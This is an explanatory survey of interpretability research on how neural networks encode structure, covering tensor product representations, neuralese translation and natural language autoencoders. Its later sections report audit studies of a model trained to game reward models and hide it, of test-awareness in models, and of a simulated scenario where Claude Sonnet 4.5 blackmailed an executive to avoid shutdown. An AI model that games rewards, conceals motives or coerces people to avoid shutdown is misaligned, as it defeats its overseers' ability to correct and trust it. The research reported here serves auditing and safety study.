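In the 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse and interleave lists of up to six letters, with ten instances of each kind. The four kinds were recurrent networks, multi-layer perceptrons (which take in a whole list at once), transformers, and *bottleneck transformers* (which have to pack the whole list into one vector). With bidirectional roles, average approximation accuracy was 0.973 for the bottleneck transformers that reversed lists and above 0.99 for the other eleven combinations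 of network and task.

The number of roles alone does not explain a good fit, although a bigger set gives the formula more numbers to adjust. The 21 bidirectional roles always did better than the 729 Wickelroles. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles often had very different accuracies, even though there are equally many of each.

Bidirectional roles have an unfair advantage because they contain all the information in both one-way schemes. If a network used only left-to-right positions, a bidirectional TPR could still fit it perfectly without using the right-to-left half of each role. A good fit therefore shows that the scheme contains enough information to reproduce the network's behaviour, but the network may use less.

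### The period at the end of a sentence

Large language models compute a vector for each token at each layer, so they don't usually have one vector for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues supposed that the vector for the period summarizes the sentence. The models they studied process text from left to right, so the period is the first token at which the whole sentence is available. Earlier studies had also found that vectors for punctuation contain information about the preceding text.

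They took period vectors from five layers in each of seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. To check that the vectors contained the text, they trained new decoders to reproduce it word for word. For simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, the decoders were always right. They were typically right more than 85 percent of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than half the time for complex sentences with several clauses or modifiers.

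TPRs fitted these vectors well. In simple sentences, the roles of subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy. In lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. With only 12 roles, the bidirectional scheme did much better than a scheme with 301, in which each word's role was the word before it.

More surprisingly, bidirectional roles, which only count words from each end, did much better on the complex sentences than syntactic roles such as "adjective modifying the subject". The decoders had learned to write out sentences in order, which might have favoured roles based on order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new decoders to produce syntax trees, written as strings of labels and brackets, from the same period vectors, but bidirectional roles still did better.

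Their explanation is that the period mainly stores the words in sequence, and that the new decoders learned to work out the syntax from that sequence. Other tokens may still contain syntactic structure, but the symbol structure in the sentence's vector is closer to a numbered list of words than to a linguist's tree.

### Replacing a language model's own vectors

The new decoders could show what was in the period vectors, but not whether the language models used it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on one model, GPT-OSS-20b from OpenAI. They gave it six tasks:

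- working out sums such as 7 + −6 * 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing past-tense sentences to the present
- turning statements into questions

They fitted a TPR for each of the model's 25 layers. Then, for every token in the part of the prompt that varied between questions, they replaced the model's vectors with the fitted ones and had the model answer from those.

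The best role scheme assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combined a word's position with the position of the token whose vector contains it. In *The spy helped the poet*, for instance, the vector for *poet* contains *spy* in the role "subject noun, seen from the object noun". *Spy* can therefore be represented differently in the vector for *poet* than in the vector for *helped*.

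With these roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. With its own vectors, its accuracy was 0.76 on the logic task, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the others. Schemes in which each token contained only itself did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine several pieces of information.

The evidence for task-specific roles is weaker. On the three grammar tasks, bidirectional roles did nearly as well. The task-specific scheme also had more roles than the bidirectional one in five of the six tasks, although in the logic task it did better with fewer. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. GPT-OSS fails about a quarter of the logic problems, and it could fail different ones with the fitted vectors and still get the same score.

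### Editing one part of the structure

If a vector is a sum of filler–role pairs, a researcher should be able to change one pair without changing the others. Soulos and colleagues introduced this intervention in 2020 and called it *constituent surgery*. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, the researcher takes the network's actual vector for Q M Z, subtracts the fitted contribution of "Z in third place" and adds that of "U in third place". The edit changes every number in the vector by a small, exact amount.

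McCoy and colleagues found that these edits almost always had the intended effect in the letter networks. In GPT-OSS, they tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3 percent. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to an 8 should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. This type of edit worked 97.8 percent of the time.

Other edits moved an element to a new role. Swapping two numbers in a sum worked 97.8 percent of the time, and moving a letter from one Python list to another worked 95 percent of the time. In the tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98 percent of the time. Moving a whole prepositional phrase worked less often, at 89.2 percent.

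These edits had to change many vectors, because each word affects the vectors of all the tokens after it. When McCoy and colleagues changed only the word's own vector, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and information about its position across the vectors of many tokens.

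Bidirectional roles had fitted the grammar tasks so well that the edits might only have been changing word order. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that move a word between the same two positions but differ grammatically. Moving *popular* to *librarian* takes it from the fifth word to the eighth in both *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian* and *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian*. The first edit moves *popular* to the object of the verb, while the second moves it away from the object.

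They then applied each edit to the other sentence. If only word order mattered, the swapped edits would work just as well. In the tense task, with this kind of sentence, the correct edits always worked and the swapped ones never did. With relative clauses, the difference was sometimes smaller. In the least clear case, the correct edits worked 98 and 100 percent of the time and the swapped ones 39 and 61 percent. So the edits depend on grammatical structure, but in some sentences their success also seems to depend partly on word order.

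### Combinations the formula has never met

Even when a TPR fits well, the network may have a separate vector for each combination, such as *cats* as a subject and *cats* as an object, because a TPR can fit those vectors too. Suppose each of 26 letters has a vector with a single 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, and each position does too. The table for any letter and position then has a single 1 in a cell that no other pair uses, so W can assign that pair any vector.

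To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the TPR. For example, the fitting data never included C in third place, although they included C in other places and other letters in third place. The formula should still predict the vector for C in third place if the network combines letters and positions systematically, but it has no basis for a prediction if the network uses a separate vector for each pair.

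They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose a list contains three withheld pairs. A decoder might correctly place all the other letters and identify the three that are left, but have to guess where they go. Three letters can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the guess would be right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!, where n! is the number of ways to arrange n things.

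They also tried the method on two artificial networks whose structure they knew. One used a TPR, and the other had an unrelated random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted both networks well when no pairs were withheld, but when some were, it succeeded on the TPR and failed completely on the random vectors. A good fit alone is therefore no evidence of systematic binding.

Almost all the real networks passed. The formula did much better than the baseline for the letter networks, apart from the standard transformers that interleaved lists, and for the period vectors, apart from the first layer of some models. For GPT-OSS, the scores on the examples used to tune the method, each with two withheld pairs and a baseline of 0.5, were:

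| Task | Without penalty | With best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Logic | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Python | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Passives | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tense | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty discourages the fitting procedure from using more dimensions than it needs, which makes it harder to give every pair its own vector. It was sometimes essential, as with the period vectors of three language models, where accuracy with five withheld pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. McCoy and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on one group of withheld pairs and reported final results on another, so the tuning doesn't invalidate the test.

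Arithmetic is the exception, as its score stayed below the baseline even with the penalty. This is possibly because there are so few digits, and three were missing from each position, which left little data for fitting the formula. The vectors may also contain partial results. The product in 7 + −6 * 3 depends on both numbers, so it can't be split into a separate contribution from each. In either case, the evidence for systematic binding is much weaker in arithmetic than in the other tasks, even though the edits to arithmetic worked well.

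### What the formula explains about other methods

If networks use TPRs, the formula should also explain why other interpretability methods work. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) derived four of these methods from the formula. They tested the derivations on small networks that copied or reversed lists of six digits, and on larger models that processed sentences with the same form as *the actor will see the chef*.

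One method is the *additive analogy*. In the best-known example, the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, is close to *queen*. For lists of digits, the formula predicts that the vector for 2 1 7, minus 3 1 0, plus 3 5 0, should equal 2 5 7, because everything cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in second place. Analogies of this kind picked out the right list 99.2 percent of the time in the small networks.

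The formula also explains linear probes. A linear probe in effect undoes W, unbinds one role and identifies the filler. Zhang and McCoy built probes directly from the fitted TPRs, and these were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way. They also built sparse autoencoders from the TPRs, with one direction for each filler–role pair. These accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the vectors on average, slightly less than trained autoencoders did.

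The fourth method, *activation patching*, copies a vector from one run of a network into another. Zhang and McCoy replaced the copied vector with one they calculated by swapping the subject in the formula. In three language models, the effects of the two kinds of patch had a correlation of at least 0.9998.

Most of these results would also follow if the network had a separate vector for every pair of filler and role. The vectors for 1 and 5 in second place would still differ by a constant step, and a sparse autoencoder could still find one direction per pair. The results mainly support the idea that each position contributes separately to a sum. The withheld pairs are better evidence that the contributions come from reusable fillers and roles.

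To derive the probes and autoencoders, Zhang and McCoy also had to recover a large table from a shorter vector, which is impossible in general. A standard mathematical technique worked after they tuned it on examples with known words and roles, but they say they have no principled explanation for why it works.

### Exact or approximate symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn's position, now called *implementationalism*, is that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. DISCOVER's results count against eliminativists, who think that successful networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind. The results might also seem to prove implementationalism right, but McCoy and colleagues favour *limitivism*, a view that Smolensky proposed in 1988. Limitivists hold that networks get closer to being symbol systems as they approach some limit, but in practice realise symbols only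 approximately.

Their main evidence comes from the period vectors of complex sentences. A decoder reproduced 71 percent of the sentences from the real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96 percent from the fitted vectors, although it was trained only on real ones.

The letter code from earlier shows how this could happen. The exact code for CA is [7, 4], but suppose a network produces [8.2, 4.6]. Undoing W gives 3.6 and 1, and since 3.6 is closer to 4 than to 3, a decoder would read the pair as DA. A TPR fitted to many such vectors averages out the errors and gives [7, 4], which the decoder reads correctly. McCoy and colleagues argue that the network's own vectors must contain the structure in some form, because otherwise the decoder would not have learned to rely on it.

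This seems right, but the comparison somewhat favors the formula. DISCOVER builds each fitted vector from the correct words in the correct positions. The language model has to compute those, and it may have lost some of them by the time it reaches the period. So the 96 percent shows that the decoder works on a clean version of the code, but not that the language model ever produces one.

McCoy and colleagues also point out that their edits to GPT-OSS worked 90.3 percent of the time, whereas edits to a true symbol system would always work. The edits alone can't settle the matter, because an implementationalist could reply that the failures come from the analyst. The analyst's role scheme or fitted contributions may be slightly wrong even if the network's own symbols are exact.

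Limitivism is also hard to test because McCoy and colleagues don't say which limit they mean. It could be unlimited training, size or numerical precision, or the absence of noise. Some versions of the view would gain support if larger or longer-trained networks fit TPRs more closely. The departures from exact symbols might also be useful, since much of language depends on likelihood and shades of meaning that strict rules handle badly.

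### What the method leaves open

The researcher has to supply the role scheme, so DISCOVER can only find structures that someone has thought of. In 2020 Soulos and colleagues had the fitting model learn its own roles, and this worked on recurrent networks that followed simple commands. McCoy and colleagues kept the hand-chosen schemes because they wanted to study how networks represent positions, in tasks where the positions were already fairly clear.

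Those tasks are narrow. The sentences come from small artificial grammars, and a short computer program could do every task perfectly. Most real uses of language are less systematic, and TPRs may describe them less well. The full replacement test covered only one language model and took more than 3,000 hours on powerful graphics processors.

The method also cannot identify which kind of binding a network uses, because a network with holographic reduced representations would fit the formula just as well as one with full tensor products. McCoy and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that networks combine fillers with roles by multiplication and add the results.

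McCoy and colleagues also don't explain how networks produce these vectors. Most networks have no component that calculates a tensor product, so they must arrive at the same arrangement some other way. The researchers compare themselves to a biologist who describes the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow.

### Why networks still fail on new combinations

Networks often make mistakes with familiar words in new positions, which they should be able to handle if they build their vectors from reusable parts. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. When *hedgehog* had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes on sentences where it was an object. Conklin and Smith's small transformers also got most of the hard questions about films wrong.

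The experiments with withheld pairs don't contradict this. McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the formula, and the networks had been trained on them. The results therefore show that a network's vectors for familiar combinations follow a system, but not what the network would do with a combination that wasn't in its training data.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations in their training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that stores one vector for each word in a table. Training arranges the vectors so that the analogy between *king* and *queen* roughly holds, although later researchers have questioned how well this works. If *queen* never appeared in the training data, training would not move its vector to the right place, and the analogy would fail even though the other vectors would be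 just as orderly.

Word2vec shows how a network could have orderly vectors and still fail on new combinations. Bartha's test for analogies guards against this kind of gap. But word2vec only looks up stored vectors, whereas a transformer calculates its vectors from the input and could in principle produce a suitable one for a new combination.

One could find out by training a network without showing it *hedgehog* as an object, fitting a TPR to its vectors for other sentences, and comparing the TPR's prediction for *hedgehog* as an object with the vector the network produces. If the two were far apart, the error would be in the encoder, as McCoy and colleagues suspect. If they matched and the network's answer was still wrong, the network would have built the right structure but failed to use it correctly.

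## The view that vectors can be translated into sentences

To fit a tensor product representation, a researcher has to guess in advance which elements and positions a vector contains. Translating the vector into ordinary sentences would remove that step, and anyone could read the result. But it would be hard to tell whether a translation was right, because there are no bilingual speakers or parallel texts to check it against, as there are for human languages.

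In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to translate messages using the situations in which speakers send them. They studied pairs of networks that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors, which they called *neuralese*. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The cars might send their exact coordinates at every step, or they might only announce when they enter and leave the intersection. Either strategy would work, so success at the game doesn't reveal which one the networks use.

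### Same meaning as same belief

Andreas and colleagues count two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation, in every context where speakers use them. A simpler rule would require the listener to do the same thing on hearing either message, but they rejected it because of cases like the following.

A speaker tells a listener which of three shapes is the target, and the listener has to pull the lever marked with the target's size, "large" or "small". One shape has few sides and is large. The other two have many sides, but one is a large hexagon and the other is small. The speaker's language has a name for each shape, but the listener's has only the words "few" and "many".

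If the only goal is for the listener to pull the right lever, the best translation of "hexagon" is "few", because no other word guarantees this. But it gives the listener a false belief about the shape. "Many" is true but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. Andreas and colleagues choose "many" because they want people to understand the network as well as cooperate with it.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far apart two beliefs are, where p is the probability that a listener gives to a situation after the original message and q is the probability after the translation. "Hexagon" gives the hexagon a probability of 1. "Many" gives it a probability of ½, so the divergence is log(1 ÷ ½), which is 0.69 with natural logarithms. "Few" gives it a probability of 0, so the divergence is infinite. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest average divergence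 over contexts.

Matching beliefs also limits how much reward the listener can lose. In simple games with rewards between 0 and 1, a translation with a divergence of at most D lowers a rational listener's expected reward by at most √(2D). A divergence of 0.005 lowers it by at most 0.1. For "many", however, the limit is 1.18, which is above the maximum reward and so guarantees nothing.

In the driving game, a computer model of a human listener had to pick which of two situations a message came from, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The model was right 77 percent of the time with messages from people, but only 57 percent with neuralese translated by matching beliefs. A more conventional method, which picks the phrase most likely to accompany the vector, gave 45 percent. Matching beliefs worked better, but it lost much of what the cars communicated. Part of the reason may be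 that it can only choose among phrases people had already used in the game, and none of them may match what a car is sending.

### A truth table for a vector

In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) used a game that let them write out a message's meaning as a table. The speaker, a network, receives up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and sends a vector of 64 numbers. The listener, another network, receives this vector and the objects without the marks, and classifies each object as a target or not. The two networks learned to play almost perfectly without any human language in their training. Andreas and Klein also had 4,170 descriptions people had written for the same game, each with a logical formula for its meaning.

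Suppose the targets are a red circle and a red square, and the only other object is a blue triangle. A person could describe the targets equally well as "the red ones" or "everything except the triangle". Because both phrases pick out the same objects, the listener's answers can't show which one the vector resembles. Andreas and Klein therefore keep the vector fixed, show the listener other sets of objects and record its answers. For the human phrase, they work out the answers from the formula.

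With three sets of three objects, the table might look like this:

| Objects | Vector | "Red" | "Not a triangle" | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square, blue triangle | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no |
| Red triangle, blue circle, red square | yes, no, yes | yes, no, yes | no, yes, yes | no, no, yes |
| Blue square, green circle, red circle | no, yes, yes | no, no, yes | yes, yes, yes | no, no, yes |

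The last column is a baseline that accepts only objects identical to one of the original targets. "Red" agrees with the vector on eight of the nine objects and on two of the three sets. The exception is the green circle, which the listener also accepts. "Not a triangle" agrees on six objects, and the exact-match baseline agrees on seven.

Andreas and Klein compared the vectors with the phrase people most often used, with the exact-match baseline and with random answers. The first three rows below show the results. The other rows are from another experiment where they altered the vectors to express "not", "or" and "and".

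| Test | Prediction | Objects | Sets | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | Random | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Exact match | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| | Human phrase | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Negation | Random | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Exact match | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| | "Not" | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Disjunction | Random | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Exact match | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
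| | "Or" | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Conjunction | Random | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Exact match | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| | "And" | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The human phrase predicts 92 percent of the listener's decisions about single objects, but the exact-match baseline already predicts 74 percent. When the phrase and the vector agree on a whole set, they pick out exactly the same objects in that set. Only agreement on the full table is good evidence that they have the same meaning, and 35 percent of messages met that standard. The network's messages therefore resemble human descriptions, but the most common human phrase is not an exact translation for about two thirds of them.

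### Negation as a matrix

Andreas and Klein also used truth tables to look for something like grammar. They collected pairs of vectors, f and f′, whose tables matched a phrase and its negation, such as "red" and "not red". They looked for a single matrix N, or grid of weights, that turns f into f′ for every pair. They used *least squares* to choose the N that minimizes the sum of ‖Nf − f′‖², the squared distance between the predicted vector Nf and the real vector f′, over all pairs.

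If each vector had only one number, N would be a single number too. Suppose the two pairs are (1, −1.2) and (2, −1.8). The best N is (1 × −1.2 + 2 × −1.8) ÷ (1² + 2²) = −0.96, which turns 1 into −0.96 and 2 into −1.92. In the real network, N is a 64 × 64 matrix that roughly reflects each vector through a central point.

To test N, Andreas and Klein applied it to new vectors and gave the results to the listener. If the original vector meant "red", the listener should now pick everything that isn't red. Its choices matched the prediction for 97 percent of objects and 45 percent of full tables. This test is better evidence than a match between tables because it intervenes on the vectors. But Andreas and Klein tested only vectors whose tables already matched a logical formula, so N may work less well on the rest.

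For "and" and "or", they looked for a matrix M that makes Mf + Mf′ close to the vector for the combined phrase. On single objects, predictions for "and" were only nine points better than the exact-match baseline. Phrases with "and" probably apply to few objects, so a prediction that rejects nearly everything is usually right. The full tables show a much larger difference, 37 percent against 1 percent.

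No matrix used in this way could be exactly right for every message. "Red and red" means "red", so Mf + Mf would have to equal f, and M would have to halve every vector. "Red or red" also means "red", so the matrix for "or" would have to halve every vector too, and "red and round" would have the same vector as "red or round". Andreas and Klein accept that neither operation is linear everywhere. They also leave open what happens when one operation follows another, as in "not red or round".

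### Writing the translation directly

Andreas and Klein matched vectors with phrases that people had written. *Neural Babel*, a 2025 project, instead trained a network to write the phrases. Its game had five objects per round and 72 rules, such as "red", "not red" and "red and circle". The speaker and listener were right 99.56 percent of the time. The translator network then had to turn the speaker's vector of 12 numbers into a rule of up to three words.

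The translator produced the right rule 38 percent of the time, or 43 percent if any rule that picked out the same objects in that round counted as correct. This second test is weaker than comparing truth tables, since "not a triangle" would pass it in the example above. About 39 percent of the outputs were not well-formed rules, apparently because the translator chose each word independently of the others. Of the rest, 71 percent picked out the right objects.

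The speaker's vectors may also have contained information about the particular objects, which a translation into a rule would leave out. After the researchers subtracted the average vector, two vectors for the same rule had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The average for different rules was −0.07.

### Models trained to describe vectors

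Researchers have used large language models to translate vectors into sentences since at least 2024. A *verbaliser* is a model trained to describe another model's vectors in sentences. It usually starts as a copy of the model under study. The researcher inserts a vector into the verbaliser's internal processing, often in place of a word in its prompt, and the verbaliser writes a description of it.

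One kind of verbaliser answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Activation Oracles* and called them activation oracles, since "activation" is another word for a representation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training, which combines questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks and predicting nearby text. The correct answers come from the text, so nobody has to interpret a vector to train the oracle.

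In one demonstration, Karvonen and colleagues used a model that had learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the model's goal. The researchers also tested oracles on tasks very different from those they were trained on, and found that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the results.

A question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles and found that simply rewording a question could shift scores by about 10 percent. One oracle, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

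Their main method, the *natural language autoencoder*, needs no questions. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns a vector into a few short paragraphs, and a *reconstructor* turns the paragraphs back into a vector. The score depends on how close the new vector is to the original, so no one needs to know what the vector means during training.

Starting from plain copies didn't work, because the verbaliser wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic therefore first trained both parts on summaries. They got the summaries by having the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one.

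Then the verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each vector, and training made the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. A penalty kept the verbaliser close to its original style. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the penalty discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can use but people cannot understand.

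The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean. If these averages are 0.15 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always produced the mean vector would score 0. Scores were between 0.3 and 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

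The descriptions also became more informative, although some gains were small. For example, accuracy on one set of classification questions rose from 83 to 86 percent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also used word analogies to test the mapping from vectors to text, and reports that it is compositional. This suggests that the verbaliser's sentences reflect some of the additive structure that Zhang and McCoy found in vectors.

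Verbalisers can help researchers find explanations they might not otherwise think of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its vectors mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious clue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the question but not the answer, and they later found such data.

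### Why a false description can score well

The autoencoder's score measures how well a vector can be reconstructed from its description, not whether the description is true. Suppose a model has only four vectors, for "carrot", "rabbit", "mouse" and "cheese". A verbaliser could describe them as "Paris", "Rome", "Cairo" and "Lima", and the reconstructor could learn which city goes with which vector. The reconstruction would then be perfect even though every description was false.

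Starting from sensible summaries makes such an extreme code unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for subtler codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean. But these tests can't show that the descriptions are true of the vectors, because a false claim is still false after it is paraphrased or translated.

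Many of these descriptions contain errors, though general themes are more often right than specific details. For example, a description might mention a particular Korean king when the text is only about Korean history. Removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones did, but the difference was not reliable enough to check single claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training while the reconstructions improved, which suggests that the reconstruction score does little to reduce false claims.

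Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, tested whether a description could pick out the right vector from 1,000 candidates. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions did so 95.7 percent of the time, but that linear probes classified the same vectors better. The descriptions must therefore have left out or garbled some of the information in the vectors. A description can identify a vector without containing much information about it.

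### Guessing from the context

A vector from the middle of a text contains a lot of information about the preceding words, so a verbaliser may recover those words and work out the rest itself. Suppose the text is "17 × 6 − 5 =" and the description mentions 97. The original model may have calculated 97, or the verbaliser, which is also a language model, may have recovered the sum and solved it. Researchers call this problem *text inversion*. It affects most of the tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used because, as they acknowledge, a model with the full text would probably do well on them.

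Researchers can reduce the problem by looking for something that isn't written in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. Verbalisers trained on the original versions of these models named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. They couldn't have copied the word, but they could have guessed it from the hints. To measure how much guessing contributes, one could give another model the same text without the vectors and count how often it names the word.

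Guessing may also explain part of Anthropic's results on *auditing*, which means investigating a model for hidden problems. The company trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with the verbaliser found the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, even without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without the verbaliser.

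The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about these flaws, and its descriptions may have reflected that knowledge instead of what the vectors contained. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a particular vector represents, but it might not matter to an auditor, since the copy's knowledge came from the suspect model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for this kind of concealed knowledge directly, for instance by checking whether descriptions reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English.

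Better evidence comes from changing the vector. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the vector's description to mention a mouse instead. They reconstructed vectors from both versions of the description and added the scaled difference to the model's own vector. The model then completed the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made that word more likely.

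Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 usually chose an even number when a prompt asked for an odd one but a formula in the instructions rewarded even ones. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, and the resulting vector made odd answers much more common. Neither word is a number, so the edit seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. The researchers warn that the model's original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the set-up and apparently couldn't be reproduced through the public version of Opus 4.6.

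### How much of a vector words can express

Even an accurate translator would leave something out if parts of a vector have no equivalent in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of several Claude models, suggests how large those parts might be. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts so it didn't depend on any one context.

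They then approximated each vector as a sum of some of these directions, typically about 25. After they allowed for what random directions would achieve, the sum never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the vectors. For vectors that represented a single concept, it usually accounted for 6 to 7 percent.

This small part had a large effect on what the model said. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced that concept with another. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they changed only the word-linked part, compared with 5 percent when they changed only the rest at the same strength. Removing the strongest word-linked directions reduced accuracy on some multi-step reasoning problems to almost zero but left most ordinary next-word predictions unchanged.

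Words may be able to express more than a tenth of what a vector contains, since variation isn't the same as information and a direction with little variation can still be important. The method also covers only concepts that have a single token, and a sentence can express relations that a list of words cannot. The researchers regard their directions as an incomplete approximation.

The autoencoders' scores of 0.6 to 0.8 may overstate how much of a vector sentences can express to a reader. The reconstructor is a language model, and its vectors contain information about any text it processes. If a description quotes a line of verse, the reconstructor may produce a vector that encodes the right grammar and line length, even if the description mentions neither. The reconstructor therefore recovers more than the reader learns from the description. This is only a possible explanation, because the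 two sets of figures come from different methods, but it fits Chalnev's finding that a description can identify a vector without describing it well.

### Rival translations

Even if verbalisers improved until nobody could find a mistake in their descriptions, other translations might be equally correct. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a reason to think so in *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" would fit the same occasions, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also its parts.

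The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and a rival translation of "gavagai" would still fit the answers if that phrase were translated to suit it. Quine concluded that two complete systems of translation could fit everything the speakers do and still conflict, with no fact that makes one of them correct. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*.

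Testing behaviour in more situations does rule out many rival translations. "Red" and "not a triangle" agree on the first set of objects in the table above but differ on the second, so showing the listener more sets can distinguish them. Andreas and colleagues' requirement that beliefs match in every context has the same effect.

No number of sets would rule out every rival translation. If every object is red, blue or green, then "red" and "neither blue nor green" always apply to the same things. Researchers can go further than Quine's linguist by examining how the network builds its vectors, but both phrases might still correspond to the same vector. Both translations would then predict the same behaviour, and the choice between them wouldn't matter for most practical purposes.

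The choice between translations matters more when one of them attributes a thought to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that mentioned a test or evaluation even when the model's answer didn't. According to Anthropic, such descriptions appeared on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The vector might mean that the model suspects a test, or only that the text looks like a benchmark problem.

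The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the model's vectors, and less often when they subtracted it. This shows that the descriptions depend on the vectors, which counts against pure guessing from the text, but it is compatible with either translation.

To tell these translations apart, researchers can check whether the information affects the model's decisions. The study of word-linked directions tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a simulated office where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Normally, the model called the situation a test in 71 percent of runs and never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. A record of how the text looked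 wouldn't obviously have affected that choice, so the result favours the translation in which the model suspects a test, at least in this scenario.

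## The view that networks should be described in their own terms

A verbaliser writes in ordinary English, and a researcher fitting a tensor product representation starts from roles such as subject and verb. Both use concepts that existed before the network did. If the network uses different concepts, an explanation in the existing ones may be easy to read and partly accurate but still fail to describe how the network produces its answers.

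This objection predates language models. In the 1980s it was about grammatical rules, and the test case was how children learn the English past tense.

### Following a rule without storing it

Children first use a few common past-tense forms correctly, such as *came* and *went*. Later they start saying *comed* or *goed*, and they turn an invented verb like *rick* into *ricked*. Then the correct irregular forms return. Many psychologists concluded from the middle stage that children had learned a rule, "add -ed", and were applying it too widely.

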